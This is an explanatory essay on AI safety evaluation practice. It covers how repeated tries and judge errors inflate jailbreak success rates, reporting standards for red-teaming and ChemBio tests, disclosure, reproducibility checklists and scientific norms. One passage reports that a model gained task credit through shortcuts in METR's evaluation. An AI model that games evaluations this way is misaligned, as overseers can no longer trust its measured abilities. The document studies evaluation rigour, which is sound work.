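Imagine a tester with 100 harmful requests and a model that has a 5% chance of complying each time it receives any of them. If the tester tries each request once, the expected success rate is 5%. If the tester makes ten independent tries and counts the request as a success when at least one works, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The success rate is then

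1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The same model now scores 40% instead of 5%. In general, if a request has a chance *p* of succeeding on one try, its chance of succeeding at least once in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Readers usually can't use this formula to convert one published rate into another, because real requests don't all have the same chance of success. Each model in the table below scores 5% with one try.

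| Chance of success on each try | Rate with one try | Rate with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all 100 requests | 5% | 40% |
| 10% for 50 requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 33% |
| 50% for 10 requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for 5 requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

The single-try rate is more useful for judging the risk that ordinary users will stumble on a harmful answer. Someone determined to get help with a weapon will try again, so the ten-try rate is a better measure of that risk, though ten tries may be far too few.

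Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. Its researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and picked the most promising, but had generated only one with the older method. Even a request with a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from those two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

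They also tried repeating unaltered requests on one of the models that had looked safest in another study. With 50 tries at each request, the success rate was 83%. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for its best specialized attack. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams didn't use an identical judge (the person or program that decides whether a response is harmful). Still, much of the specialized attack's apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

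Counting tries in the same way isn't enough if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that are equally unsafe, each producing harmful responses half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. With 100 responses from each model, the arithmetic works out like this:

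| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the judge catches (of 50) | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses it wrongly flags (of 50) | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Responses judged correctly | 80% | 80% |

Developers who report only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this. They would need to check it separately for each model.

The requests can also be faulty. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activity clearly did so. A high success rate on the others would mainly show that the model answers acceptable questions.

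Success rates are still useful for comparing a developer's own models. A developer that runs the same requests on last year's model and this year's, with the same number of tries and a carefully checked judge, can learn whether its safeguards have improved. Comparisons between two companies' figures are less reliable because the companies have usually made these choices separately. Records of every attempt would sometimes let readers recalculate the figures fairly, but papers often don't even define the rate clearly.

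### The STREAM reporting standard

Medicine dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on what a report of a clinical trial must contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a similar standard for safety tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the test is built and graded, how testers draw out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. A report should include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment.

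The standard covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, so it doesn't apply to red-teaming. It is also for judging the report rather than the test, so a thorough description of a badly designed test could score well, though readers could at least see that the design was bad.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, the best-documented test met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly. In Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-documented test met 5 of 19. In OpenAI's card for o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

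The companies could do much better by copying one another. Reed and colleagues counted 23 STREAM criteria, after allowing for alternatives such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full by at least one. No report even partly met the remaining seven, which included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

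Such details can change how two models compare. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The report had named the easier format, but a reader who saw only those scores could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

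All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers would probably have scored lower. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over the years.

A version for red-teaming could keep many of the criteria and add the testers' instructions, their independence and the repairs that followed. OpenAI's playbook already covers part of this by recommending that reports on outside tests state the claim under test, the system and its safeguards, the number of attempts, the methods and the checks for misleading results. Such checks can change a result substantially. When METR removed the tasks on which GPT-5.4 had gained credit through shortcuts, its estimate of how long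 a task the model could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6. But the playbook's closing list doesn't include who paid the testers or what the developer did with their findings.

### What developers can disclose safely

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of successful prompts would show attackers what works, and even a remark that one safeguard is weak could help them choose a target. Published test questions can contaminate the training data of later models. Outside testers may also learn commercial secrets, and Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

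Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* accepts most of these reasons. It recommends that testers withhold dangerous datasets, attack techniques and some of their test questions from the public, but share more with trusted institutions and the developer. It still favours openness by default, and asks even testers who withhold information to describe their set-up in general terms and disclose conflicts of interest.

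The reasons for secrecy don't cover most of what a reader needs in order to judge an exercise. A developer could publish something like this:

> We paid twelve biosecurity specialists to test the release version for 15 working days, with safeguards on and off. They could send prompts and read the model's reasoning but could not inspect its weights. We asked them to test whether the model would help with biological weapons, and we had agreed to delay the launch if they found any severe fault. They found two, so we delayed the launch and fixed both. The same team then tested again and found no others. We could remove dangerous details from their report but could not change its conclusions.

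An attacker would learn almost nothing from this paragraph. It would be more sensitive if one of the faults remained, because announcing the fault might encourage people to look for it. The developer could then withhold that sentence until it had fixed the fault, or show the details to an independent body that would publicly confirm what it had seen, which is how McCaslin and colleagues handle sensitive information in STREAM. Similarly, if the exact text of the instructions is dangerous, the organizers can still describe its length, the harms it named and whether it included examples.

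Disclosing how independent the testers were is just as safe, although it may be harder to agree to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses contracts for outsiders who work inside a company with deep access to its systems. These contracts may restrict copying and let the developer review notes, which can make the developer more willing to grant access. But too much control over the notes could undermine the assessment or make it less credible. The developer can publish the terms of that control without publishing the notes.

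Developers almost never publish the protocol behind a red-team summary or the reasoning behind its risk threshold, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, which proposes tiers of disclosure for sensitive evidence. Security concerns can explain why the prompts are missing, but not why a report omits the number of testers or how many days they had. Ren and colleagues suggest another motive, that the results may damage a company's reputation. Disclosing that outsiders had four days and black-box access would give an attacker little help, but it would embarrass a company that had called its testing extensive.

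## Reproducibility checklists and safety claims that cannot be rerun

A published experiment ought to be easier to check than a red-teaming exercise. Most machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so someone with the same code, data and hardware can in principle repeat them. Conferences began pressing authors to make this possible around 2019, and code sharing has become the field's clearest example of a norm that researchers increasingly follow. It has helped least with claims that a powerful model is safe, because outsiders often can't rerun the tests behind them.

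### What a rerun can show

Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector had a high error rate for older men. Other researchers could check this finding by:

- rerunning the original code on the same photographs
- repeating the study independently, with their own code and newly labelled photographs
- testing the conclusion by another method, such as recording how often a camera app built on the detector misfires on older customers

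*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls a result "reproducible" only if rerunning the work with the same data and tools produces it again. A result is "replicable" if it holds with new data, "robust" if it holds under a different analysis, and "generalisable" if it holds when both change. Other researchers use these words more loosely, so two published "reproducibility rates" may measure different things.

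Sharing code lets others rerun an experiment, but the rerun repeats any mistakes in the original. For example, a team might train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and accidentally put images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. The model scores 95%, partly by recognizing patients it has already seen. Anyone who runs the code will also get 95%, but the model may do much worse at another hospital. A careful reader might find the error in the code, but running the code wouldn't reveal it. Researchers call this error data leakage, and in 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan linked it to a reproducibility crisis in the sciences that use machine learning.

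*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes other faults that released code can repeat or conceal. Researchers may train a model several times and report only the best attempt, drop difficult examples from the test, or raise a score with processing steps they barely mention. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may even recreate a table by reading numbers the researchers saved earlier. Running that script does not test whether the experiment produces those numbers.

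Repeating a study independently is a harder test. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and had succeeded with 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. As Pineau and colleagues acknowledge, authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help. But the gap also suggests that many failures came from details missing from the paper, not from false results.

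### The NeurIPS program of 2019

Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two AI conferences held between 2013 and 2016. According to the summary in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), the typical paper documented only 20–30% of what another team would need to reproduce the work.

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a compulsory checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require authors who presented experiments with a new algorithm to share their code by the deadline for the final version.

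| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

Code sharing at NeurIPS rose from under half of accepted papers to nearly three quarters in a year, although authors could still refuse. Some had objected that companies would have to give away proprietary software. Many authors from industry held back their code at first, but most reported sharing it by the final deadline.

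The other parts of the program had a more mixed reception. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, often as a university course project. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Reviewers seemed to want code more than they used it. They reported 3,881 times that they wished a paper had come with code, but when one did, they looked at the code less than half the time (2,255 of 5,298). Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the papers.

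It is also unclear how much of the rise in code sharing the program caused. ICML reached 67% in the same year with softer wording. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. Among papers with experiments, the share offering open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. At NeurIPS, that share grew by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after the checklist.

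They repeated this before-and-after comparison for seven kinds of detail at each conference. Improvement sped up in 15 of the 35 cases, which is no better than chance. The exception was the description of computer hardware, which improved faster afterward at every conference. At NeurIPS, its annual gain rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points. Authors can usually describe their hardware in a sentence without giving away anything valuable, so checklists may work best on this kind of omission.

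The norm of sharing code was clearly spreading before conferences wrote it into their checklists, but the checklists may still have helped. As more authors share their code, those who don't are probably harder to persuade, so growth might have slowed without the checklists.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose conclusions others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64% over the decade. This estimate is much less reliable because it depends on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data, and 5 of 15 that shared only data.

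### From a link to working code

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if it mentioned a link. Hicsonmez and colleagues tried to download the code and had a language model inspect what they found. The table gives their results as shares of all the NeurIPS papers they collected.

| What they found | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A link that seemed to lead to the paper's code | 66% | 86% |
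| A repository they could download | 48% | 65% |
| Training or test code inside it | 38% | 51% |
| Trained model weights | 14% | 21% |

Broken promises don't explain all of the drop from one row to the next. The language model sometimes mistook a link to somebody else's software for the authors' own code, and purely theoretical papers may have no code to share. But some repositories contained little more than a short description, and Hicsonmez and colleagues write that "code coming soon" notices more than a year old are easy to find.

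Code sharing may have stopped growing. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, but their counts show a smaller change. The share of papers with code fell from 51% to 49% at NeurIPS and rose slightly at ICML. The largest drop was at ICCV, a computer vision conference, from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

Released code may still not run. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that users reported in the repositories of 1,149 papers, selected from a pool of 12,686. Papers with no reported problems may not be reproducible either, since perhaps nobody tried to run their code. NeurIPS had advised authors to include files listing the other software their code needs, but *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found these files no more common in repositories for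 NeurIPS papers than in those for ICML or ICLR papers.

### Do the answers match the work?

Someone who fabricated an experiment could tick every box on a reproducibility checklist. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* therefore says the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". In 2019, reviewers confirmed that code was available for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors claimed to have provided it, though some reviewers may have missed it.

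Contradictory answers are the easiest checklist errors to find. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* finds at least one contradiction in the checklists of 281 papers (15.5%) from EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. For example, some authors answered that they had neither used nor created any artifacts, such as datasets or software, then that they had documented them. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than deceit, because someone lying would probably have made the answers consistent. The true error rate could be much higher, since this method misses any false answer that doesn't contradict another.

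Comparing checklist answers with the paper is more demanding. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model did this for 234 papers whose authors had volunteered. Over 70% of the authors surveyed found it useful, but their most frequent complaint was inaccuracy. In a separate test, rewriting the explanations for the answers improved the model's assessments even though the papers were unchanged. Even an accurate assistant of this kind could confirm only that a paper reports error bars, not that they were calculated correctly.

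Dong and colleagues went further and compared authors' statements with their code. Before the STAI-X 2026 conference published its 36 accepted papers, their authors stated which command would produce each main table and figure, how long it would take, and how closely the output should match the paper. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes checking each of the 133 results.

The agent got fresh output for 48 results and failed to get any for the other 85. It judged that 68 of the failures gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because an experiment needed five hours of computing or used private medical data. Three of the 48 results that ran still needed an explanation or a repair. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors, covering ten papers, over problems such as missing code and differences between the code and the paper. They eventually closed all 20, although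 nobody had fully reproduced some of the results.

That is a much better response than a checklist alone is likely to get. It probably helped that the organizers would not include a paper in the proceedings while a request was unresolved. However, the conference was small, whereas NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025.

The authors' statements also affected what the agent asked for. When Dong and colleagues reran the audit on the ten papers with requests, the agent asked the authors to act in 58% of its assessments with completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. An honest statement that the data is private can prevent a pointless exchange. But an author could also declare a result only partly reproducible to avoid questions about it, so the lower percentage could reflect candour or evasion.

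Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a less demanding check for authors who can't release their models. Authors would submit training logs, the model's outputs and the code that scores them, and a reviewer would rerun only the scoring. In a trial with five reviewers, the rerun took about five minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one. The check would catch a miscalculated score, but not forged outputs.

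### Ten alignment papers

Alignment research aims to keep the goals and behaviour of capable AI systems acceptable to people. Its claims are often harder to verify than ordinary benchmark results, because one successful run can show that a model is able to do something, but no number of runs can prove that it will never do something dangerous. Independent attempts to disprove safety claims are therefore especially valuable.

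They also seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety tests, two on interpreting models' internal workings, and one on robustness.

| What the paper does | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risks | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
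| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the criterion for transparency | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Meets the criterion for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |

Finding no cases in ten papers doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Navaie used the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate *p* that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed rate. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. When the observed rate is zero in a sample of *n* papers, the condition is

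*p* ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides, dividing by *p* and rearranging gives the upper limit:

*p* ≤ *z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 27.8%

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. That may well be true, but the confidence interval accounts only for chance in which papers were chosen. One person coded all ten papers, and if that person missed a single case, the observed rate would be 1 in 10 and the upper limit would rise to 40.4%. Navaie calls the results indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

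The criterion may also undercount replications, because other teams usually repeat a study after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite their work. A search for later replications would be fairer to older papers.

In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several principles. Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but the reported averages range from 0 for red-teaming to 1 ("partial") for interpretability and robustness. This suggests that some authors do part of what verification requires, and that the zero in the pilot partly reflects the pilot's stricter criterion.

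The contrast between nine papers and none is still plausible, because authors can write a paragraph on limitations by themselves in an afternoon, while independent verification requires another team willing to spend its own time and computing power checking their claim.

### The most consequential claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, published in May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". Anyone can check a standard image-recognition result if the authors have released the code, the weights and a fixed test set. But when a company reports that its model gave red-teamers no dangerous help with weapons, outsiders may get only a few paragraphs of prose.

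The ranking is the team's own assessment, not a measured correlation. Their best example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which they consider the most cooperative kind of disclosure now available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organizations published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and many of the capability tests relied on internal methods that nobody else could repeat.

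Some inversion would probably occur even if every developer were candid, because the most capable models are expensive to run and some tests are too dangerous to publish. But these constraints don't make the safety claims better supported.

Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose that authors list every safety claim in a paper, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to one of three tiers. The examples below come from an imaginary paper they made up.

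| Tier | What the authors disclose | What the claim can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion | Training raised the refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94% |
| Controlled | The full material to confidential reviewers, and a summary to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion | The model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts |
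| Restricted | The claim, and why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a decision to release the model | Ninety days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents |

The restricted tier is the best part of the proposal because it lets authors withhold tests only if they also weaken their claims. A company that couldn't share its tests even in confidence would have to replace "our model is below the danger threshold" with something like "we ran tests that we cannot share, and they gave us no reason to delay the release".

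The controlled tier is the main answer to the objection that publishing safety tests can be dangerous. Medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in private. But a confidential panel could leak material or become too friendly with the companies it reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude company staff, limit members' terms to three years, log access to the material, and bar members from judging anyone they had worked with in the previous five years. They concede that there are few qualified reviewers, and would begin with at most five papers a year.

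Another objection is that a test can be perfectly reproducible and still fail to predict how a model behaves once people use it. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose requiring authors to state the test conditions, so that readers can see what the evidence does not cover.

Vishwarupe and colleagues are less convincing on whether companies would take part. Critics might argue that strict rules would drive companies away from NeurIPS, or that companies don't need its approval anyway. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from its failure to meet even the controlled tier. But many of the claims companies use to justify a release appear in system cards, which no conference reviews. Anthropic did not need a reviewer's approval to place Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1. A NeurIPS standard would affect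 such claims only if regulators or customers adopted it, much as other conferences adopted the NeurIPS checklist.

The proposal would start with another checklist. In the first year, authors would declare whether their paper makes a safety claim and choose its tier, and ordinary reviewers would check that the answers were coherent. The contradictions at EMNLP suggest that some declarations would be careless.

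### Why safety benchmarks go out of date

A safety benchmark with public questions and scoring code is easy to rerun, but its score can become less meaningful over time. People who discuss eating disorders online may invent new terms to avoid moderation, and a test built on the old terms would miss the new ones. Published questions can also contaminate later models' training data. For both reasons, someone has to keep replacing the questions.

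In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies. Only one updated a benchmark regularly, estimating an expiry date for each published dataset and treating the work as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The benchmark developers knew that benchmarks go out of date, but they had little reason to update theirs, since an update might not bring them another paper or audience. One had meant to maintain a benchmark after posting it on Hugging Face and presenting it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone was using it and lost the incentive. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that was difficult to get. Time and money were also obstacles.

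The interviewees with industry experience said that for deployed products they relied on internal tests, which drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, instead of published benchmarks. Companies keep these tests current because they use the results to make decisions, but they rarely share the tests. Outsiders may therefore be able to rerun only the published benchmarks, which nobody maintains.

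Five people, recruited mainly through personal networks and social media, can't show how common this is, but their reasons for stopping suggest a fairly modest remedy. Li and colleagues propose that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect information on who uses each benchmark and share it with the developers. They also propose that universities and companies agree on when to update or retire a benchmark. A developer who knew that several companies relied on an old test would at least have a reason to fix it.

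## Scientists' ideals and what they expect of their colleagues

Researchers may let a benchmark go out of date because they lack time, money and credit, and perhaps also because they see their colleagues doing the same. For decades, sociologists and psychologists have compared scientists' ideals with their conduct and with what they expect of one another, though mostly outside machine learning.

### Merton's norms and Mitroff's counternorms

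In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms he thought scientists shared. Aviles and Vertesi (2026) report that teachers still present them as "the norms" of science. Merton inferred them from what scientists wrote about the scientific spirit and from their indignation when a colleague broke the rules. In 1974 Ian Mitroff, who had studied scientists working on the Apollo moon missions, argued that scientists also recognize a counternorm, or rival standard, for each of the four. Bray and von Storch (2014), in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, define the pairs roughly as follows. The examples are imaginary.

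| Norm | Counternorm | A researcher following the norm | A researcher following the counternorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communalism: findings belong to the whole scientific community | Solitariness: scientists may keep findings secret, at least until publication | Releases the training code with the paper | Keeps the code private until a second paper is ready |
| Universalism: judge a claim by impersonal criteria | Particularism: judge it partly by who made it | Reruns a famous lab's test before relying on it | Accepts the score because the lab is famous |
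| Disinterestedness: have no emotional or financial stake in the result | Interestedness: have a personal stake in how others receive it | Reports the test on which the model did worst | Leaves that test out before a product launch |
| Organized skepticism: stay sceptical about results, including one's own | Dogmatism: promote one's own theory or finding | Pays a red team to look for faults | Cites only the tests the model passed |

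Documentation and reproducibility depend mostly on communalism, and red-teaming on organized skepticism.

Mitroff argued, in a passage quoted by Davis (2007), that science would probably collapse if scientists followed any of the norms without restraint, so he did not see the counternorms as mere excuses for bad behaviour. A red-teamer who published every working attack on the day of its discovery would follow the norm of communalism perfectly but endanger the public.

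The same person can accept a norm and its counternorm. Bray and von Storch surveyed 286 climate scientists, about 7% of those they contacted. Most respondents strongly favoured sharing research materials and letting others use their data after publication, but they were divided over whether they had a right to keep initial findings secret to get full credit. They disagreed more about when to share than about whether to share. The NeurIPS authors from industry who withheld their code at submission and released it by the final deadline may have held similar views.

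### Rules or justifications?

Sociologists also disagree about what these norms are. Even Merton acknowledged that scientists deviate from them, and the sociologist of science John Ziman wrote that norms "do not describe realities". Both points count against the simplest view, that norms describe how scientists usually behave. Harriet Zuckerman, another sociologist, thought of norms as standards that scientists consider when they act and that others use to judge their behavior. On her view, a norm against hiding data can matter even if many scientists hide data, as long as they feel guilty or their colleagues object.

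Michael Mulkay, who was more sceptical, argued in 1976 that scientists use both norms and counternorms to justify what they have done, so that the norms are closer to a vocabulary than to a set of rules. For instance, a company might cite openness when it releases one model and security when it withholds the next, although its real reason both times was commercial.

The excuses for late safety reports fit both Zuckerman's view and Mulkay's. When Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", it acted like a company that expects others to judge it by the norm, but it also chose a convenient word. A better test is whether people who endorse the norms more strongly behave differently, which they shouldn't if the norms are only a vocabulary.

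### Do stronger ideals go with better conduct?

In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, Brooker and Allum (2024) analysed a 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. Respondents rated five statements based on Merton's norms, such as "Researchers should openly share new findings with colleagues". They also reported how often in the past three years they had engaged in eight questionable research practices, which fall short of fraud but make published work less trustworthy. Examples are hiding a result that contradicts one's theory and listing an author who did little of the work.

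Researchers who were more committed to the norms reported fewer of these questionable practices, but the relationship was weak. A commitment one standard deviation higher went with a questionable-practices score 0.15 standard deviations lower. Squaring 0.15 suggests that commitment accounts for roughly 2% of the variation between researchers. When Brooker and Allum added commitment to their statistical model, the unexplained variation between individuals fell by about the same proportion, from 0.84 to 0.82.

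This is some evidence against the idea that norms are only words, but it isn't decisive because both measures are self-reported. Researchers who want to look good might exaggerate their ideals and hide their lapses.

Workplace culture had a similarly small association. For each standard deviation higher that researchers rated their workplace as collegial and free of harmful publication pressure, they scored 0.10 standard deviations lower. People in industry scored about 0.2 higher than academics. Differences between organizations accounted for less than 1% of the variation, which surprised Brooker and Allum and suggested to them that individual differences matter more.

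That figure may understate the influence of colleagues. Brooker and Allum identified organizations by the domain of each respondent's email address, so a careful lab and a careless one at the same university count as one organization. *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior*, a survey of academics in Amsterdam, attributes a large share of the misbehaviour they perceived to departmental norms and mutual suspicion. But it may overstate the influence of colleagues, because the same people described both the research climate and the misbehaviour, and an unhappy researcher might judge both harshly.

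Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, surveyed 3,050 researchers and looked at the norms separately. The results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes that a belief in openness will produce openness:

| Factor | Association with questionable practices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organized skepticism | −0.15 | −0.20 to −0.10 |
| Universalism | −0.14 | −0.18 to −0.10 |
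| Communalism | −0.04 | −0.08 to 0.00 |
| Publication pressure | +0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 |

Communalism, the norm closest to documentation and code sharing, had the weakest association. But most of the practices in the score, such as citing papers without reading them, have little to do with sharing, so a researcher who believes in openness and releases all their code may still engage in them.

A survey about particular practices is a fairer test. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) asked economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists whether they supported posting data or code online and whether they had ever done it. The correlation between support and practice was 0.32 overall and 0.44 among published authors, who had more chances to act on their views. Ferguson and colleagues compare this to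 the correlation between height and weight. They also checked people's claims against public websites and judged the self-reports 80% accurate, which makes exaggeration a less likely explanation for the correlation.

Endorsement seems to affect practice, or at least to accompany it, particularly when researchers ask about the specific practice instead of a general ideal. But even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained, and many supporters had never posted anything.

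### What scientists think of one another

*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) is the best-known survey of scientists' views of their colleagues. It covered 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Respondents rated the norms and counternorms in three ways: what scientists should do, what they did themselves, and what other scientists typically did. Wicherts (2017) summarizes the results in round numbers in *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*.

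| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| What scientists should do | Over 90% subscribed to the norms |
| What respondents did themselves | About 30% did not always follow the norms |
| What their colleagues typically did | Over 60% thought colleagues mostly followed counternorms, such as secrecy over sharing |

The shares measure different things, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. The 30% includes scientists who lapse once a year, while the 60% think the typical colleague behaves badly most of the time. Still, respondents clearly rated their ideals highest, their own conduct slightly lower, and other scientists' conduct much lower. On average, they saw other scientists' behaviour as more counternormative than normative, especially in competitive fields.

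*Adherence to norms and counter-norms* (Gilmore, 2024) describes a similar result from a small study of 63 undergraduate research interns and their mentors (Kardash and Edwards, 2012). The mentors supported Merton's norms more strongly than their students did, but believed that real scientists behaved more in line with the counternorms.

About 70% of scientists say they consistently follow the norms, yet 60% believe the typical scientist does not. Either many scientists overrate their own conduct or many underrate their colleagues', and both mistakes are probably common.

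There is good evidence that researchers flatter themselves. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. About 44% said better, 55% said equally well, and fewer than 1% said worse. On average, respondents placed themselves 0.65 points above "as much as other researchers" on a seven-point scale, and researchers can't on average be better than the average researcher. This is a stronger argument than the one Lindkvist and colleagues make, that most of a group can't be better than its median member, because the 44% who said "better" could all be above the median. Only a third of those invited replied, so the respondents may have been a little more conscientious than the rest, but this is unlikely to explain why almost nobody chose "worse".

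Scientists also think better of one another than the Anderson survey might suggest. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which American scientists and other graduates were randomly assigned to rate either a typical scientist or a typical highly educated person. Both groups gave the scientist higher marks for integrity and cooperativeness. This is compatible with the survey, because a scientist may think that colleagues fall well short of Merton's norms and still trust them more than people in other professions.

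### Following a norm only if others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explained in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) why these opinions of colleagues might matter. She argued that people follow a social norm when they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may penalize them if they don't (a normative expectation). A moral conviction doesn't depend on these expectations, so someone who refuses on principle to fake data will refuse even if everyone else in the department does it.

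Bicchieri's account is about how beliefs affect conduct, whether or not those beliefs are correct. It is easy to confuse with pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not.

In each of two hypothetical departments of 100 researchers, 80 people think every model should have a full model card, but only 30 of them write one.

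| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Think everyone should write a full card | 80 | 80 |
| Average guess at how many think so | 80 | 35 |
| Write a full card | 30 | 30 |
| Average guess at how many do | 30 | 30 |

In Department A, the 50 supporters who don't write cards would do so if they believed that at least 60 colleagues did. They know that only 30 do, so they don't. A survey of opinions wouldn't help because everyone already knows what it would find. The department needs a way for people to start together, such as an agreed date for everyone to begin. If all 50 started, 80 people would be writing cards and nobody would have a reason to stop.

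In Department B, the 50 would write cards if they believed most colleagues approved. Most colleagues do approve, but each of the 50 thinks the others consider cards a waste of time. They keep quiet about their own views, which makes the mistake harder to correct. Publishing a survey of opinions might be enough here.

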